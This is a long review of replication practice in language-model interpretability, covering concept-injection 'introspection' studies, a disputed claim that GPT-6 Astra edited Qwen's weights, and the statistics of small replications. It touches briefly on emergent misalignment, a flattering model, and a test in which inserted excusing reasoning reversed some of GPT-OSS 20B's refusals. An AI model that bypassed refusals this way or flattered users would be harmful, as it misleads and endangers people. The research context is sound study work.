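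Hahami and colleagues compared the shifts directly in Llama 3.1 8B. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy. But the injection moved L by almost the same amount when they asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting with the highest accuracy, the shift was 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across all settings, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

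They then designed tasks that the model couldn't solve just by being pushed towards "yes". The model identified which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, where chance is 10%. It also identified the more strongly injected of two sentences with up to 83% accuracy. It could do neither when the injection came after the early layers. Injecting so close to the input may be much like changing the words, so the model may only have been picking out a strange sentence. The results still show that an altered state can influence a later answer in a specific way, even in a small model.

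### Three controls on 14 models

*Introspection or entropy?* injected 50 nouns into each model at seven depths and five strengths, and ran three tests for other explanations.

The first was a factual control, similar to the one Hahami's team used. For each model, the author calculated

introspection score = change in L for the detection question − change in L for the factual question

The average score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual models' scores ranged from about −2.8 for one Qwen model and one OLMo model to 4.1 for a small Qwen model. The average therefore doesn't support a general ability, though particular models could still have it.

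In a mismatch control, the author named a concept in the question, such as "oceans", and injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that could identify the concept in its activations should move towards "yes" more when the two matched. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. The author took this as evidence against introspection, but a model that detects injections without identifying their content would give the same result.

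The inversion control reversed the correct answers. The model had to say whether this was a control trial without an injection, and the factual questions became ones like "Is the Earth round?" The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Effect of the injection | "Was this a control trial?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes every answer towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
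| Makes the model less certain | Towards "no", if it started at "yes" | Towards "no" |
| Allows the model to detect the injection | Towards "no" | Little change |

The results differed a lot between models, but a clearer pattern appears when the questions are sorted by the model's initial confidence. Injections tended to move L towards zero from either side, and the strongest preferences moved the most. A model that strongly favors "no" when asked whether it has received an injection could therefore move towards "yes" just because the injection makes it less confident in all its answers. The author suspects that there is more than one effect, since this explanation doesn't account for every model's average. This explanation also fits poorly with the nearly identical shifts that Hahami and colleagues found for different questions.

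### Switching off the steering before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment so that the injected vector could not directly push the model toward an answer. They steered Qwen only while it processed the opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, asked about the injection and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". A transformer stores information about each token it reads for attention heads to use later, and Qwen could detect the injection only through this stored information. The project grew out of a blog post, *Small models can introspect, too* (2025), which included code that compared conversations with and without an injection.

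With an accurate description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The team then added a document that explained how earlier states can reach later computations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Filler text of the same length had much less effect.

This doesn't mean the model understood the explanation. The team tried 24 combinations of question and background text, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 84%. The best combination paired meaningless filler with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The informative document also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Success on the vague question is easier to explain without introspection, because injecting a concept does make it salient.

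In a forum post, vgel, Vaněk and other members of the same team reported that Qwen couldn't name the injected concept without a list of options, but did better when choosing from a shuffled list of nine. They measured success as mutual information, which is how much the model's choices reveal about the injected concept. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). They used the logit lens to read the choices from layer 62 of 64, because the signal weakened in the final layers. With that prompt, they recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

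Pearson-Vogel objected that the 14-model study had run a different experiment. The study's code kept steering the model while it answered, so the vector could directly raise the probability of "yes" or of the concept's name. The Qwen experiment removed the vector before the model answered. Pearson-Vogel also pointed out that a general bias towards "yes" can't explain how the model picks the right item from a list.

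Both points are sound, but Lederman and Mahowald object that the list test shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel's team accepts this. The 14-model study had also argued that controls measured in probabilities can hide large shifts, and this applies to the Qwen experiment. Probabilities for its factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a rise from 0.01% to 0.2% would be a shift of 3 in L. Probabilities for questions about common misconceptions moved by up to 25.8 points, sometimes more than for the question about injection.

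However, a general loss of certainty doesn't explain the effect of the informative document. In a rough conversion from the average probabilities, L started at about −6.2 without the document and rose by 0.4. With the document, it started at about −4.8 and rose by 4.4. If injections simply moved L towards zero, it should have risen more without the document, where the "no" was more confident.

### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

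Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect changes to their activations or just notice that something is odd. Ordinary injection experiments can't distinguish the two, because something is odd on exactly the trials where the activations were changed. The team therefore added trials that left the activations alone but told the model that it was "obsessed" with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

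Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both passed the usual test, detecting a substantial share of injections with few false alarms. When they had to choose between an injection and no intervention, they also classified many of the "obsessed" trials as injections. Neither option described those trials, so the team added a third, that someone had manipulated the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely passed the usual test but also failed the three-option test.

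Singh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary test can't establish introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent facts about its own states. A simple rule that reported an injection whenever the activations became too large would also pass. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they acknowledge that a model could monitor its own states without knowing where an unusual one came from.

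Their results also show how much a model's reports depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in their experiment, but Pearson-Vogel's team reached 88.6% accuracy with the same model when the prompt included the informative document.

### Opposite results on Llama 3.1 405B

The independent researcher injected two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", into Llama 3.1 405B. None of the 400 injection trials, which covered five strengths and two versions of the prompt, met all four scoring criteria. The model wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept at lower strengths, and named the concept but wrote nonsense at higher ones. A finer search between those strengths found no setting that worked.

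Lederman and Mahowald's positive result on the same model contradicts this less than it seems to, because Llama did best in their experiment at layer 30 of 126. The researcher had used layer 84, because Claude had done best about two-thirds of the way up, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Llama at layer 70 claimed to detect an injection in only 4.3% of coherent answers, and at layer 80 it named the right concept in only 0.7%. As with Trott's attention heads, the best position in one model was a poor guide to the best in another.

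Besides the reduced numerical precision, the choice of concepts could explain the null result. In Gemma, the detection rate ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

The researcher still tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training in very large Claude models. The results on open models contradict this if "the ability" means detecting injections at all. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models all detected them without Anthropic's training, and some of these models had far fewer parameters than Llama 3.1 405B. Some also met the stricter standard of both detecting the injection and naming the concept, which Gemma did in 4.6% of trials at a strength of 2.

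Macar and colleagues also have evidence about which kind of training matters. They tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developers released from successive stages of training. The pretrained model often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. The next copy, trained to imitate example answers, had a false-alarm rate 11.5 percentage points higher than its detection rate. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the detection rate was 9.8 points higher than the false-alarm rate. The team got a similar result when they applied DPO themselves, but saw almost no benefit when they shuffled which answer counted as better. DPO is a common method, so this ability doesn't seem to need anything unique to Anthropic.

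The researcher's post also wrongly says that Macar's team improved detection "on Anthropic models"; the paper studies Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. The mistake may have arisen because the two lead authors belonged to Anthropic's Fellows programme and Lindsey was an adviser. The mistake matters because the post uses Macar's findings to suggest that Anthropic's training weakened the gate features in Claude, and nobody has published a test of that.

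The paper provides evidence against another suggestion in the post, that the gates might be the same as the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests. When Macar's team removed the refusal direction from Gemma, the gates continued to work. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate of detecting and naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, slightly above Claude's 20%. Gemma was therefore better able to report injections than its ordinary answers showed, and the same could be true of Llama.

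A narrower version of the researcher's idea may still be true, that Anthropic's training makes Claude unusually good at naming injected concepts or unusually willing to report them. One reader objected that the 14-model study counted against an explanation based on training. The researcher replied that the study included no Anthropic model, and the reader agreed that the decisive test would have to use Claude.

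### What the open models support

The best-supported part of Lindsey's claim is that some models report injections much more often than they raise false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found this, as did Singh's team, both without Anthropic authors. Macar's team found it with Anthropic's help. Together, the three teams tested models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Macar's results also support Lindsey's finding that pretrained models need further training before they can do this. The evidence is much weaker for small models, and in Llama 3.1 8B the control fully explains the yes-or-no result.

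It is more doubtful that models can identify what was injected. Open models sometimes name the right concept, but steering can make a model say that word without recognizing the concept. The list test is harder to dismiss because the steering has stopped and the model must answer with a number. However, it has produced good results for only some of nine hand-picked concepts.

Researchers disagree on whether detection amounts to introspection. Lederman and Mahowald say that open models seem able to introspect, and compare them to people who notice that something is wrong and then invent an explanation. Singh's team requires evidence that the model represents its own state as such, which neither Lindsey nor any replication has provided. The gate features in Gemma are a start, because they show how an injection leads to a "yes", but they could belong to a general system for noticing anything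 unusual.

Only Anthropic can find out whether Claude's 20% result would hold under the newer controls. It could measure the shift in L for factual questions, ask Opus about injections into another model, and run the "obsessed" prompts. It could also compare Claude at different stages of training, as Macar's team did with OLMo.

An easier step would be to publish all of Opus's wrong guesses, with near misses counted separately. Lindsey reports that one variant of Opus 4, trained to avoid refusals, sometimes claimed to detect a thought when nobody had injected one. Its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

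## How corrections are published, answered and rewarded

Much of the argument about introspection took place in blog posts, forum comments and successive drafts of papers, as is normal in this field. A correction usually starts as a post with code. Readers inspect the code and comment, the original authors reply or fix something, and occasionally the exchange leads to a paper.

### From a post to a paper

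Code matters because written descriptions leave things out. Pearson-Vogel's objection to the 14-model introspection study, for example, came from reading its code.

Comments are the fastest check because finding one fault is much quicker than repeating a whole experiment. A reader found the misplaced function in Bloom's SAE training code within a day of its release. But catching a fault this way depends on the right person happening to look, and people who cite the result later may never read the comment.

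The original team can often answer questions that outsiders can't, as when Anthropic offered an explanation for the strange rare features in Nanda's SAEs.

A paper usually includes more tests than a post. Nanda's weekend post on Othello-GPT, for example, led to a fuller study with one of the original authors. Reviewers can also change a conclusion, as when they persuaded Jacopin to soften his claim that small models improvise their rhymes.

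A replicator may never write up a correction, or the correction may reach only a fraction of the people who saw the claim. The original authors may also answer a criticism in one place and leave the headline unchanged. Some of this happened in November 2026, after a widely read post about editing a model's weights.

### "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"

On 2 November, four researchers at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can "natively" read and write the weights of neural networks. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text. It correctly named the game, Breakout, without running any code, and did the same for three other games. In the main experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition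 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The first score was so low because of a known fault in which the model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens when it writes out its reasoning before answering ("thinking mode"). This happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33% afterwards.

The news spread before anyone outside had checked it. The same day, the VentureBeat article *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reported a roughly sixfold improvement. The Chinese news article *GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that the announcement on X had more than 5.5 million views after about 14 hours, but also warned readers that the work was only a blog post.

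Outsiders could check the claims quickly because the team had released almost everything. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the team for publishing every prompt and reply, the code Astra ran and the evaluation behind each number. The team also put the edited model on Hugging Face as *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*.

**Reading weights.** Three bloggers responded on 3 November. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran the team's prompts on a much smaller model than Astra. The smaller model named Pac-Man after 46 minutes, Breakout after 52 and Pong after 65, and was still working on the fourth game, Freeway, when he published. The task therefore doesn't need a frontier model, although one attempt per game is little evidence of how often the smaller model would succeed.

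Goedecke (2026) explained in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* why the task may be easier than it sounds. Each network receives its game as a grid, and its inputs have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". He used three lines of Python to map how strongly the first layer responds to each square. In Breakout, the weights for the player lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Repeating Willison's test without the labels would show how much they help.

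Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, listed what Astra could do in each experiment. Astra worked directly from raw weights only on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. To fix Qwen, it could write Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal complained that the post's summary made these two techniques look like one. Astra also failed to identify a language model that flatters its users when it could run code on the weights but couldn't run the model. Once it could see attention patterns, it was right on all three pairs, but Maier points out that guessing would achieve this one time in eight.

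**Writing weights.** The team had also asked Astra to write small game-playing networks from scratch. Maier argued that Astra had designed an ordinary program and translated it into weights, and that the team should have compared the network with the same program written as code. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) later asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Claude used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning, and Toumbourou found something very similar in Astra's network for playing Go, which supports Maier's reading.

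Also on 3 November, the user carlostoledo1891 opened an issue in the team's code repository. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the user first reproduced the low baseline, then turned off thinking mode, the model's default setting. The unedited Qwen model then scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts answers.

Jonathan Coletti also tested both models, as did Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, and Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*. Their scores on MATH-500 were close to the original ones:

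| Who ran the test | Unedited, thinking on | Edited, thinking on | Unedited, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 7.9% | 48.1% | – |
| carlostoledo1891 | 7.2% | – | 44.0–51.7% |
| Coletti | 7.4% | 50.2% | 45.8% |
| Barry | 7.0% | 50.9% | – |
| Syed | – | 55.7% | 41.0% |

The edit clearly has a real effect, but the original comparison made it look far more useful than it is. In Coletti's tests, the edited model with thinking on scored only 4.4 percentage points higher than the unedited model with thinking off. The comparison also depends on the token limit. carlostoledo1891 found that the unedited model's score with thinking off fell to 30.0% when the limit was 8,000 tokens instead of 32,768.

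In an FAQ, Takehi's team replied that it had chosen "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". That is a fair defence of the claim that Astra repaired a fault, but not of the claim that it made the model six times better at maths. The team had never quite made the second claim, and wrote in the body of the post that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". But the opening summary led with the jump from 7.9% to 48.1%, and most headlines repeated that.

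Novaknown also overstated the evidence by telling readers that anyone who downloaded the edited model got a slightly worse one. Coletti found that, with thinking off, the edit lowered the model's score by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and by 1.4 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Syed found a slightly higher score on GSM8K and a lower one on MATH-500, though the MATH-500 difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

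### What the edit turned out to be

Later checks explained how the edit works. Barry reconstructed Astra's method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one sensible and one repetitive in each pair, and ran them through Qwen. The difference between the average activations gave a "loop direction", u, which Astra scaled to a length of 1. An MLP's output is a sum of columns of weights, wⱼ, each multiplied by an activation, hⱼ. In each of two layers, Astra picked the 64 columns that wrote the most u on looping text and changed them to

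wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

With α = 1, a column no longer writes anything along u. Astra used α = 6, so a column that used to write 1 unit along u now writes 1 − 6 = −5, and its push towards looping becomes a push five times as strong in the opposite direction.

Novaknown got this wrong six days after Barry's explanation, reporting that Astra had removed the pattern so that the layers could no longer write it. Goedecke had made a different mistake, writing that Qwen gets stuck after 32,000 tokens, so that only problems needing more than that fail. But 32,768 was the limit that Takehi's team had set. Most problems need far fewer tokens, and half of the answers from one model that Syed had repaired took under 1,200.

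The formula also shows that Astra's edit is a form of steering. It changes the MLP's output by

−α[Σⱼ hⱼ(u · wⱼ)]u

which is always some multiple of u. The only difference from adding a fixed vector is that the amount depends on the current activations. On 17 November, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, set out this equivalence and improved the edit by training the part that decides how hard to push. They also gave Astra credit for one choice. Its short invented texts produced a much better loop direction than Qwen's real output did. Barry found a smaller advantage, with a score of 51.7% using Astra's direction and 47.8% using one he had made from Qwen's own reasoning.

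Barry's main contribution was a simpler way to choose the weights. He looked for the smallest total change that pushes looping text away from u while barely affecting productive text. This is a standard optimisation problem called a linear program. Solving it took a few minutes, whereas Astra had spent about eight hours on trial and error. Using Astra's direction, the solution changed 16,291 weights instead of 130,188 and worked equally well.

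Syed supplied two missing comparisons, ordinary training of a similarly small number of weights and the same training at random positions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 1,398 carefully chosen weights raised this to 42.9%, but training the same number of random ones raised it only to 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, about as many as Astra changed, training random ones raised the score to 43.4%. For this fault, then, changing only 0.016% of a model does not show that the edit was precisely targeted. Astra still had to find the right values without training, and in its own control a random direction barely helped.

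At the original limit of 32,768 tokens, 52.1% of answers were finished and correct with Astra's edit, compared with at most 46.7% with any of Syed's own. Adding one of Syed's edits to Astra's at half strength raised the rate to 62.2%. The project, which began as an attempt to supply a missing control, thus confirmed the original result and improved on it.

### Experiments run by an AI agent

Takehi's team made a bold claim that other people later qualified, whereas Elie Bakouch stated his qualifications at the start. His *J-space, open models*, published in July 2026, extends an Anthropic paper on what it calls a workspace. Anthropic had found that the middle layers of its closed models contain a set of directions that steer what the model writes. Bakouch wanted to know, among other things, how long this steering lasts and whether open models have the same structure.

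An AI agent suggested some of the experiments, ran them almost autonomously on a computing cluster and wrote the article, with Bakouch discussing the design and results as it went. In a note at the top, he warns that everything else is "vibe coded" and that he is "not an expert in this domain". He adds that he would never have had time to do the experiments himself.

One experiment shows how such work can go wrong and how its authors can catch the mistake. The agent altered the residual stream at one layer and measured how much this changed the model's final layer at later tokens. In six open models, the influence of the middle layers seemed to fade very little between about 12 and 96 tokens after the change, as one might expect of a workspace that keeps information available. But each text was only 128 tokens long, so an effect 96 tokens later could only come from a change in roughly the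 first 30 tokens, and early positions may behave differently from later ones.

The project therefore remeasured two of the models on texts of 4,096 tokens. In Qwen3, the effect at 96 tokens had been 56% of the effect at 12, but on the longer texts it was 26%. The effect kept fading beyond the old limit without leveling off. Changes to the early layers also had longer-lasting effects than changes to the middle layers. These results count against the most literal idea of a workspace, but Anthropic's claim that these directions steer the model doesn't depend on that idea.

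The article states that every number was "re-derived from the committed result files". That would catch a copying mistake, but not a badly designed experiment. The 56% figure accurately summarized the files and still gave the wrong impression. Bakouch published the data, along with a version of the article for AI agents and a prompt that readers can give to their own agents. This makes the work easy to explore, but an agent that explains the same files isn't an independent check on them.

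His warning is honest and useful, but readers can't tell from it which results to distrust. Someone with more expertise still has to look for problems like the short texts. Agents make experiments much easier to run, so a limited number of experts could soon have many more reports of this kind to inspect.

### What replicators get out of it

Joseph Miller, whose team re-scored the IOI circuit, says few people do this work because reimplementing an experiment takes a long time and often brings little reward. Rerunning published code is usually easy, but reimplementing the experiment is how people notice bugs and poor design choices. Miller suspects that many AI safety papers contain important flaws of this kind that nobody ever finds. He did the work mostly because he was already building a software library.

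Even successful replications can go almost unnoticed. One researcher repeated the experiment behind "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The researcher removed every training example containing a well-known unsafe command, to see whether those examples were responsible, and the model still misbehaved. The researcher reported this useful control only in a comment on Twitter. The same person later spent three hours repeating parts of another paper on the day it came out, and again shared the result on social media.

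People who replicate research often have a reason besides checking the result. Contributors to nnsight are turning recent papers into tutorials for the library, and a start-up has considered replications as a test of its automated research system and as marketing. In their follow-ups to the weight-space post, Barry, Wang's team and Syed all combined their checks with a new method, which gave them something of their own to publish. The simplest and perhaps most important check, turning thinking mode off, appeared as a GitHub issue.

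A replicator who finds a better method can write a paper about it, while one who finds that a result is roughly right has very little to show for the work. This difference affects which corrections people write. Bounties might help, because they would pay for the check whatever the outcome.

### Two new venues

In 2026, two established events gave replications a place of their own. BlackboxNLP opened a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results, with double-blind review. The organisers acknowledge that such work is "typically challenging to publish". Their Reproducibility Challenge has four themes:

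- **Baselines:** comparing a method with stronger, more recent or deliberately trivial alternatives.
- **Ablation:** using the original code to find out which parts of a method produce the result.
- **Generalizability:** trying the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Benchmarking and evaluation:** measuring the outcome in another way, including whether people find the method useful.

The checks on the weight-space post would have covered most of this list. For example, Syed's random positions are a baseline, and Willison's laptop test is about generalizability.

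The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has published replications for years, and in 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Eligible papers include successful, partial and failed replications, as well as studies of AI tools that replicate papers. Accepted authors present their work at the main conference in Sydney, which gives a replication much more visibility than a forum post.

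However, the NeurIPS track covers only replications of work that top conferences and journals have published since 2025. That seems to exclude the weight-space post and findings that Anthropic has published only on its own website. Such claims often have the most readers and the least outside review. BlackboxNLP seems more flexible, since its call doesn't require established results to have appeared in particular venues, and its reading list includes forum posts.

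It is too early to judge either venue by its results, because BlackboxNLP scheduled its workshop for late October 2026 and NeurIPS runs from 6 to 13 December.

### Speed and attention

The main advantage of informal publication is speed. Three critiques and the thinking-off test appeared within about a day of the weight-space post. Researchers who submitted to the BlackboxNLP challenge at the end of July had to wait until 8 September for a decision, and a formal correction delayed that long would probably have reached readers after they had forgotten the claim.

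Blogs and forums can also publish results that a journal would probably reject. The null result on introspection in Llama 3.1 405B would have made a thin paper, but the post is still useful because it lists its settings, so others can compare it with results from the same model. Critics can also question each other in public. At the end of his article, Goedecke added a reply to two Hacker News commenters, one of whom doubted that his maps made the games obvious.

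Posts can appear without anyone checking them, which is an obvious weakness. It affects corrections, as Goedecke's and Novaknown's mistakes show, but it affects the original claims more. A reviewer of the weight-space post might well have asked for the score with thinking off. That score would then have appeared next to the 7.9% from the start, and the sixfold headline would have been hard to write.

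Corrections also tend to reach a smaller audience than the claims they address. By the time Wang's team published its analysis, the lead author's announcement had almost 10 million views. A copy of the analysis on the forum LessWrong had a score of 3 and no comments soon after it appeared. Views and votes measure different things, and some people will have read the analysis on Wang's own site, but the difference in audience is probably very large.

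Some critics did find a large audience. Willison linked to both Honnibal and Goedecke. Jay's *MIT神作被锤爆* (2026) reported Honnibal's criticism to Chinese readers on 5 November, including his comparison of the post to a stage magician's act. A vivid accusation like this spreads more easily than a table of scores with thinking mode off, even when the table is more informative.

Formal review wouldn't ensure that people notice a replication, because one published in a journal can be just as easy to overlook. The original authors are in the best position to help, since they can add the missing comparison to the summary at the top of their post, where people who follow old links to the claim will see it.

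## How small replications mislead

A correction can be wrong even if it reaches everyone who read the original claim. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and it can also find a spurious one, especially when the team had to search for settings that work.

### What 400 failed trials rule out

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. Suppose a model correctly reports an injected concept on a fraction r of trials, and false alarms are so rare that one success is convincing. With n independent trials,

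power = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The number of trials required grows quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| True success rate | Trials for 80% power | Trials for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 14 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |

By this standard, the null result on introspection in Llama 3.1 405B looks very strong. If all 400 trials were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, since a rate of 0.75% would produce 400 failures in a row only about 5% of the time.

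However, the trials covered 20 combinations of concept, strength and prompt, with 20 trials each. An injection that is too weak has no visible effect and one that is too strong produces nonsense, so perhaps only one combination had a real chance of success. If the true rate there was 5%, all 20 trials would fail 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), compared with about 1% of the time if it was 20%, as in Claude. The experiment could therefore rule out a rate like Claude's at the settings it covered, but not one like the 4.6% that Gemma reached.

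Testing only two concepts is a bigger problem. If each concept either works in Llama or doesn't, and 78% of them work, two concepts picked at random would still both fail about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so two failures are compatible with most concepts working. The replicator chose two concepts that had worked on Claude rather than picking at random, and nobody knows whether those are easier or harder than average for Llama.

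Concepts differ a great deal in how easily models detect them. Lindsey notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. Macar and colleagues tried 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and split them by whether the model detected them at least 32% of the time. The 242 concepts that met this threshold had an average detection rate of 66.1%, and the other 258 averaged 8.8%. A replicator who drew two of the 500 at random would get both from the weaker group about 27% of the time.

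### Trials that share a concept, a prompt or a model

Trials on the same concept share whatever makes that concept easy or hard, so each new trial adds less information than the last. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) explains how to account for this in tests of language models, where many questions may be about the same passage. On one reading test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one).

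When all groups are the same size, a simple formula gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative about the average:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. For the Llama experiment, n is 400 and m is 200, so the trials are equivalent to 400 independent trials if ρ is 0 but only two if ρ is 1. The gap between Gemma's two groups of concepts corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35, which would make the 400 trials equivalent to about six independent ones.

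Running more trials on the same concepts soon stops helping. With n now standing for the number of concepts and K for the number of trials on each,

variance of the average = (V + S/K) ÷ n

V is the variation in the true success rate from one concept to another, and S is the average noise in a single trial. A larger K reduces only the noise. Evan Miller works through a case in which true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. On that assumption, the same 400 trials give very different precision:

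| Design | Standard error of the average success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 concepts, 200 trials each | 20.5 percentage points |
| 20 concepts, 20 trials each | 6.8 percentage points |
| 400 concepts, 1 trial each | 2.5 percentage points |

All three designs need the same number of test runs. The extra concepts add only the computing time to make their vectors, which is small compared with that of the test runs.

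The choice of prompt can also mislead a small replication. Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the introspection prompt, and one that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the much larger Qwen3 235B. A team that used only that version on Gemma would have reported a failure, however many trials it ran. Rewording a question also adds less evidence than writing a new one, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups all paraphrases of a question when it estimates uncertainty.

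An experiment on one model has a sample size of one for claims about models in general. Running thousands of trials can measure that model's behavior very precisely but may still reveal little about how another model will behave.

### How far a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed replication should count. Let π be the probability that the claim is true before the test, w the power of the test, and α its false-positive rate, meaning the chance of a positive result if the claim is false. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

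π(1 − w) ÷ [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

Suppose a researcher is 70% confident that a claim generalises and the false-positive rate is 5%. If the test has 30% power, a failure lowers that confidence only to 63%:

0.7 × 0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.63

If the test has 90% power, the same failure lowers it to about 20%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a replicator reports a failure without estimating the power.

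The power also depends on which claim is being tested. The Llama experiment had high power against the claim that Llama reports those two concepts as often as Claude does at a similar relative depth. It had much less against the claim that Llama can report injected concepts at all, because Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from Llama at a far earlier layer. The replicator needed to test the second claim to support the broader conclusion that the ability depends on Anthropic's training.

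Extra trials don't help if the intervention is too weak to change the outcome. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether reasoning inserted before the answer could reverse GPT-OSS 20B's decision to refuse a request. Text that excused the request reversed none of seven refusals, which seemed to show that the refusals were final. A later test used excuses of increasing strength, and the strongest reversed six of ten refusals, then five of ten when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. Chance probably doesn't explain the first result, since a true reversal rate of 50% would produce no reversals in seven trials less than 1% of the time. The model had refused those requests very firmly, and the first text was probably too weak to reverse the refusals.

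Reblitz-Richardson notes that 0 of 7 is compatible with a true rate of up to 43%, using the shortcut that the 95% upper limit after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n. The shortcut overestimates the limit for such a small sample, but the exact limit of 35% is still far from zero.

### How free choices create false successes

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison chosen in advance. Suppose a team tries five strengths at each of four layers and reports the best of the 20 results. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring settings usually give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the best result can't calculate it.

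A high false-positive rate makes a successful replication much weaker evidence. With 90% power and a 70% prior probability that the finding is true, a success raises that probability to about 98% if the false-positive rate is 5%, but only to 77% if the rate is 64%.

Searching for settings is legitimate when the original ones are unpublished, provided the team then tests its chosen settings on fresh prompts. Jacopin's rhyme experiments show how much results can depend on such choices. In one combination of model and transcoder, he changed a single added feature, replacing the top feature for a whole rhyme group with the one closest to the target word, and the best steering effect rose from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. In other combinations the broader feature worked better, so no simple rule would have picked the best feature everywhere. On Llama 3.2 1B, correcting how his program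 ranked features turned an effect close to zero into a rise of about 0.9 in the target word's probability.

Replicators also choose how to measure success. By the simplest count, Jacopin's steering at the line break made Gemma use the new rhyme more often, and a standard test gave p = 0.03. When he excluded lines that ended in the added word itself, the p-value rose to 0.42. Someone who stopped at the first count could have announced that rhyme planning replicates in a small open model.

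The choice of layer can create an apparent difference between two models. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly refusals responded to adding harmful content and to removing it. At layer 16, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B differed by 1.03 on a measure of this imbalance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.61. Further tests suggested that Llama's answer was already determined before layer 16, so the intervention came too late to measure the imbalance properly. At layer 12, the difference was only 0.26.

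Large ratios can make almost any intervention look impressive. Experiments on words that the model would almost never write can produce the largest ratios, because those words' probabilities have the most room to multiply. A word with a probability of one in ten million can become a thousand times more likely and still appear only once in ten thousand attempts. A word that starts at 30% can't quadruple, because its probability can't exceed 100%.

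Jacopin had this problem with his own controls. He had decided in advance that random features should raise the target word's probability by less than a factor of ten. Only Gemma met that standard. In the other two combinations he tested, many random features or directions raised the probability of common words such as "that" by factors of 10 to 200. Yet none raised the target's probability above 0.00007, far less than the real rhyme features did. He switched to an absolute limit on the probability and disclosed the change.

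### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

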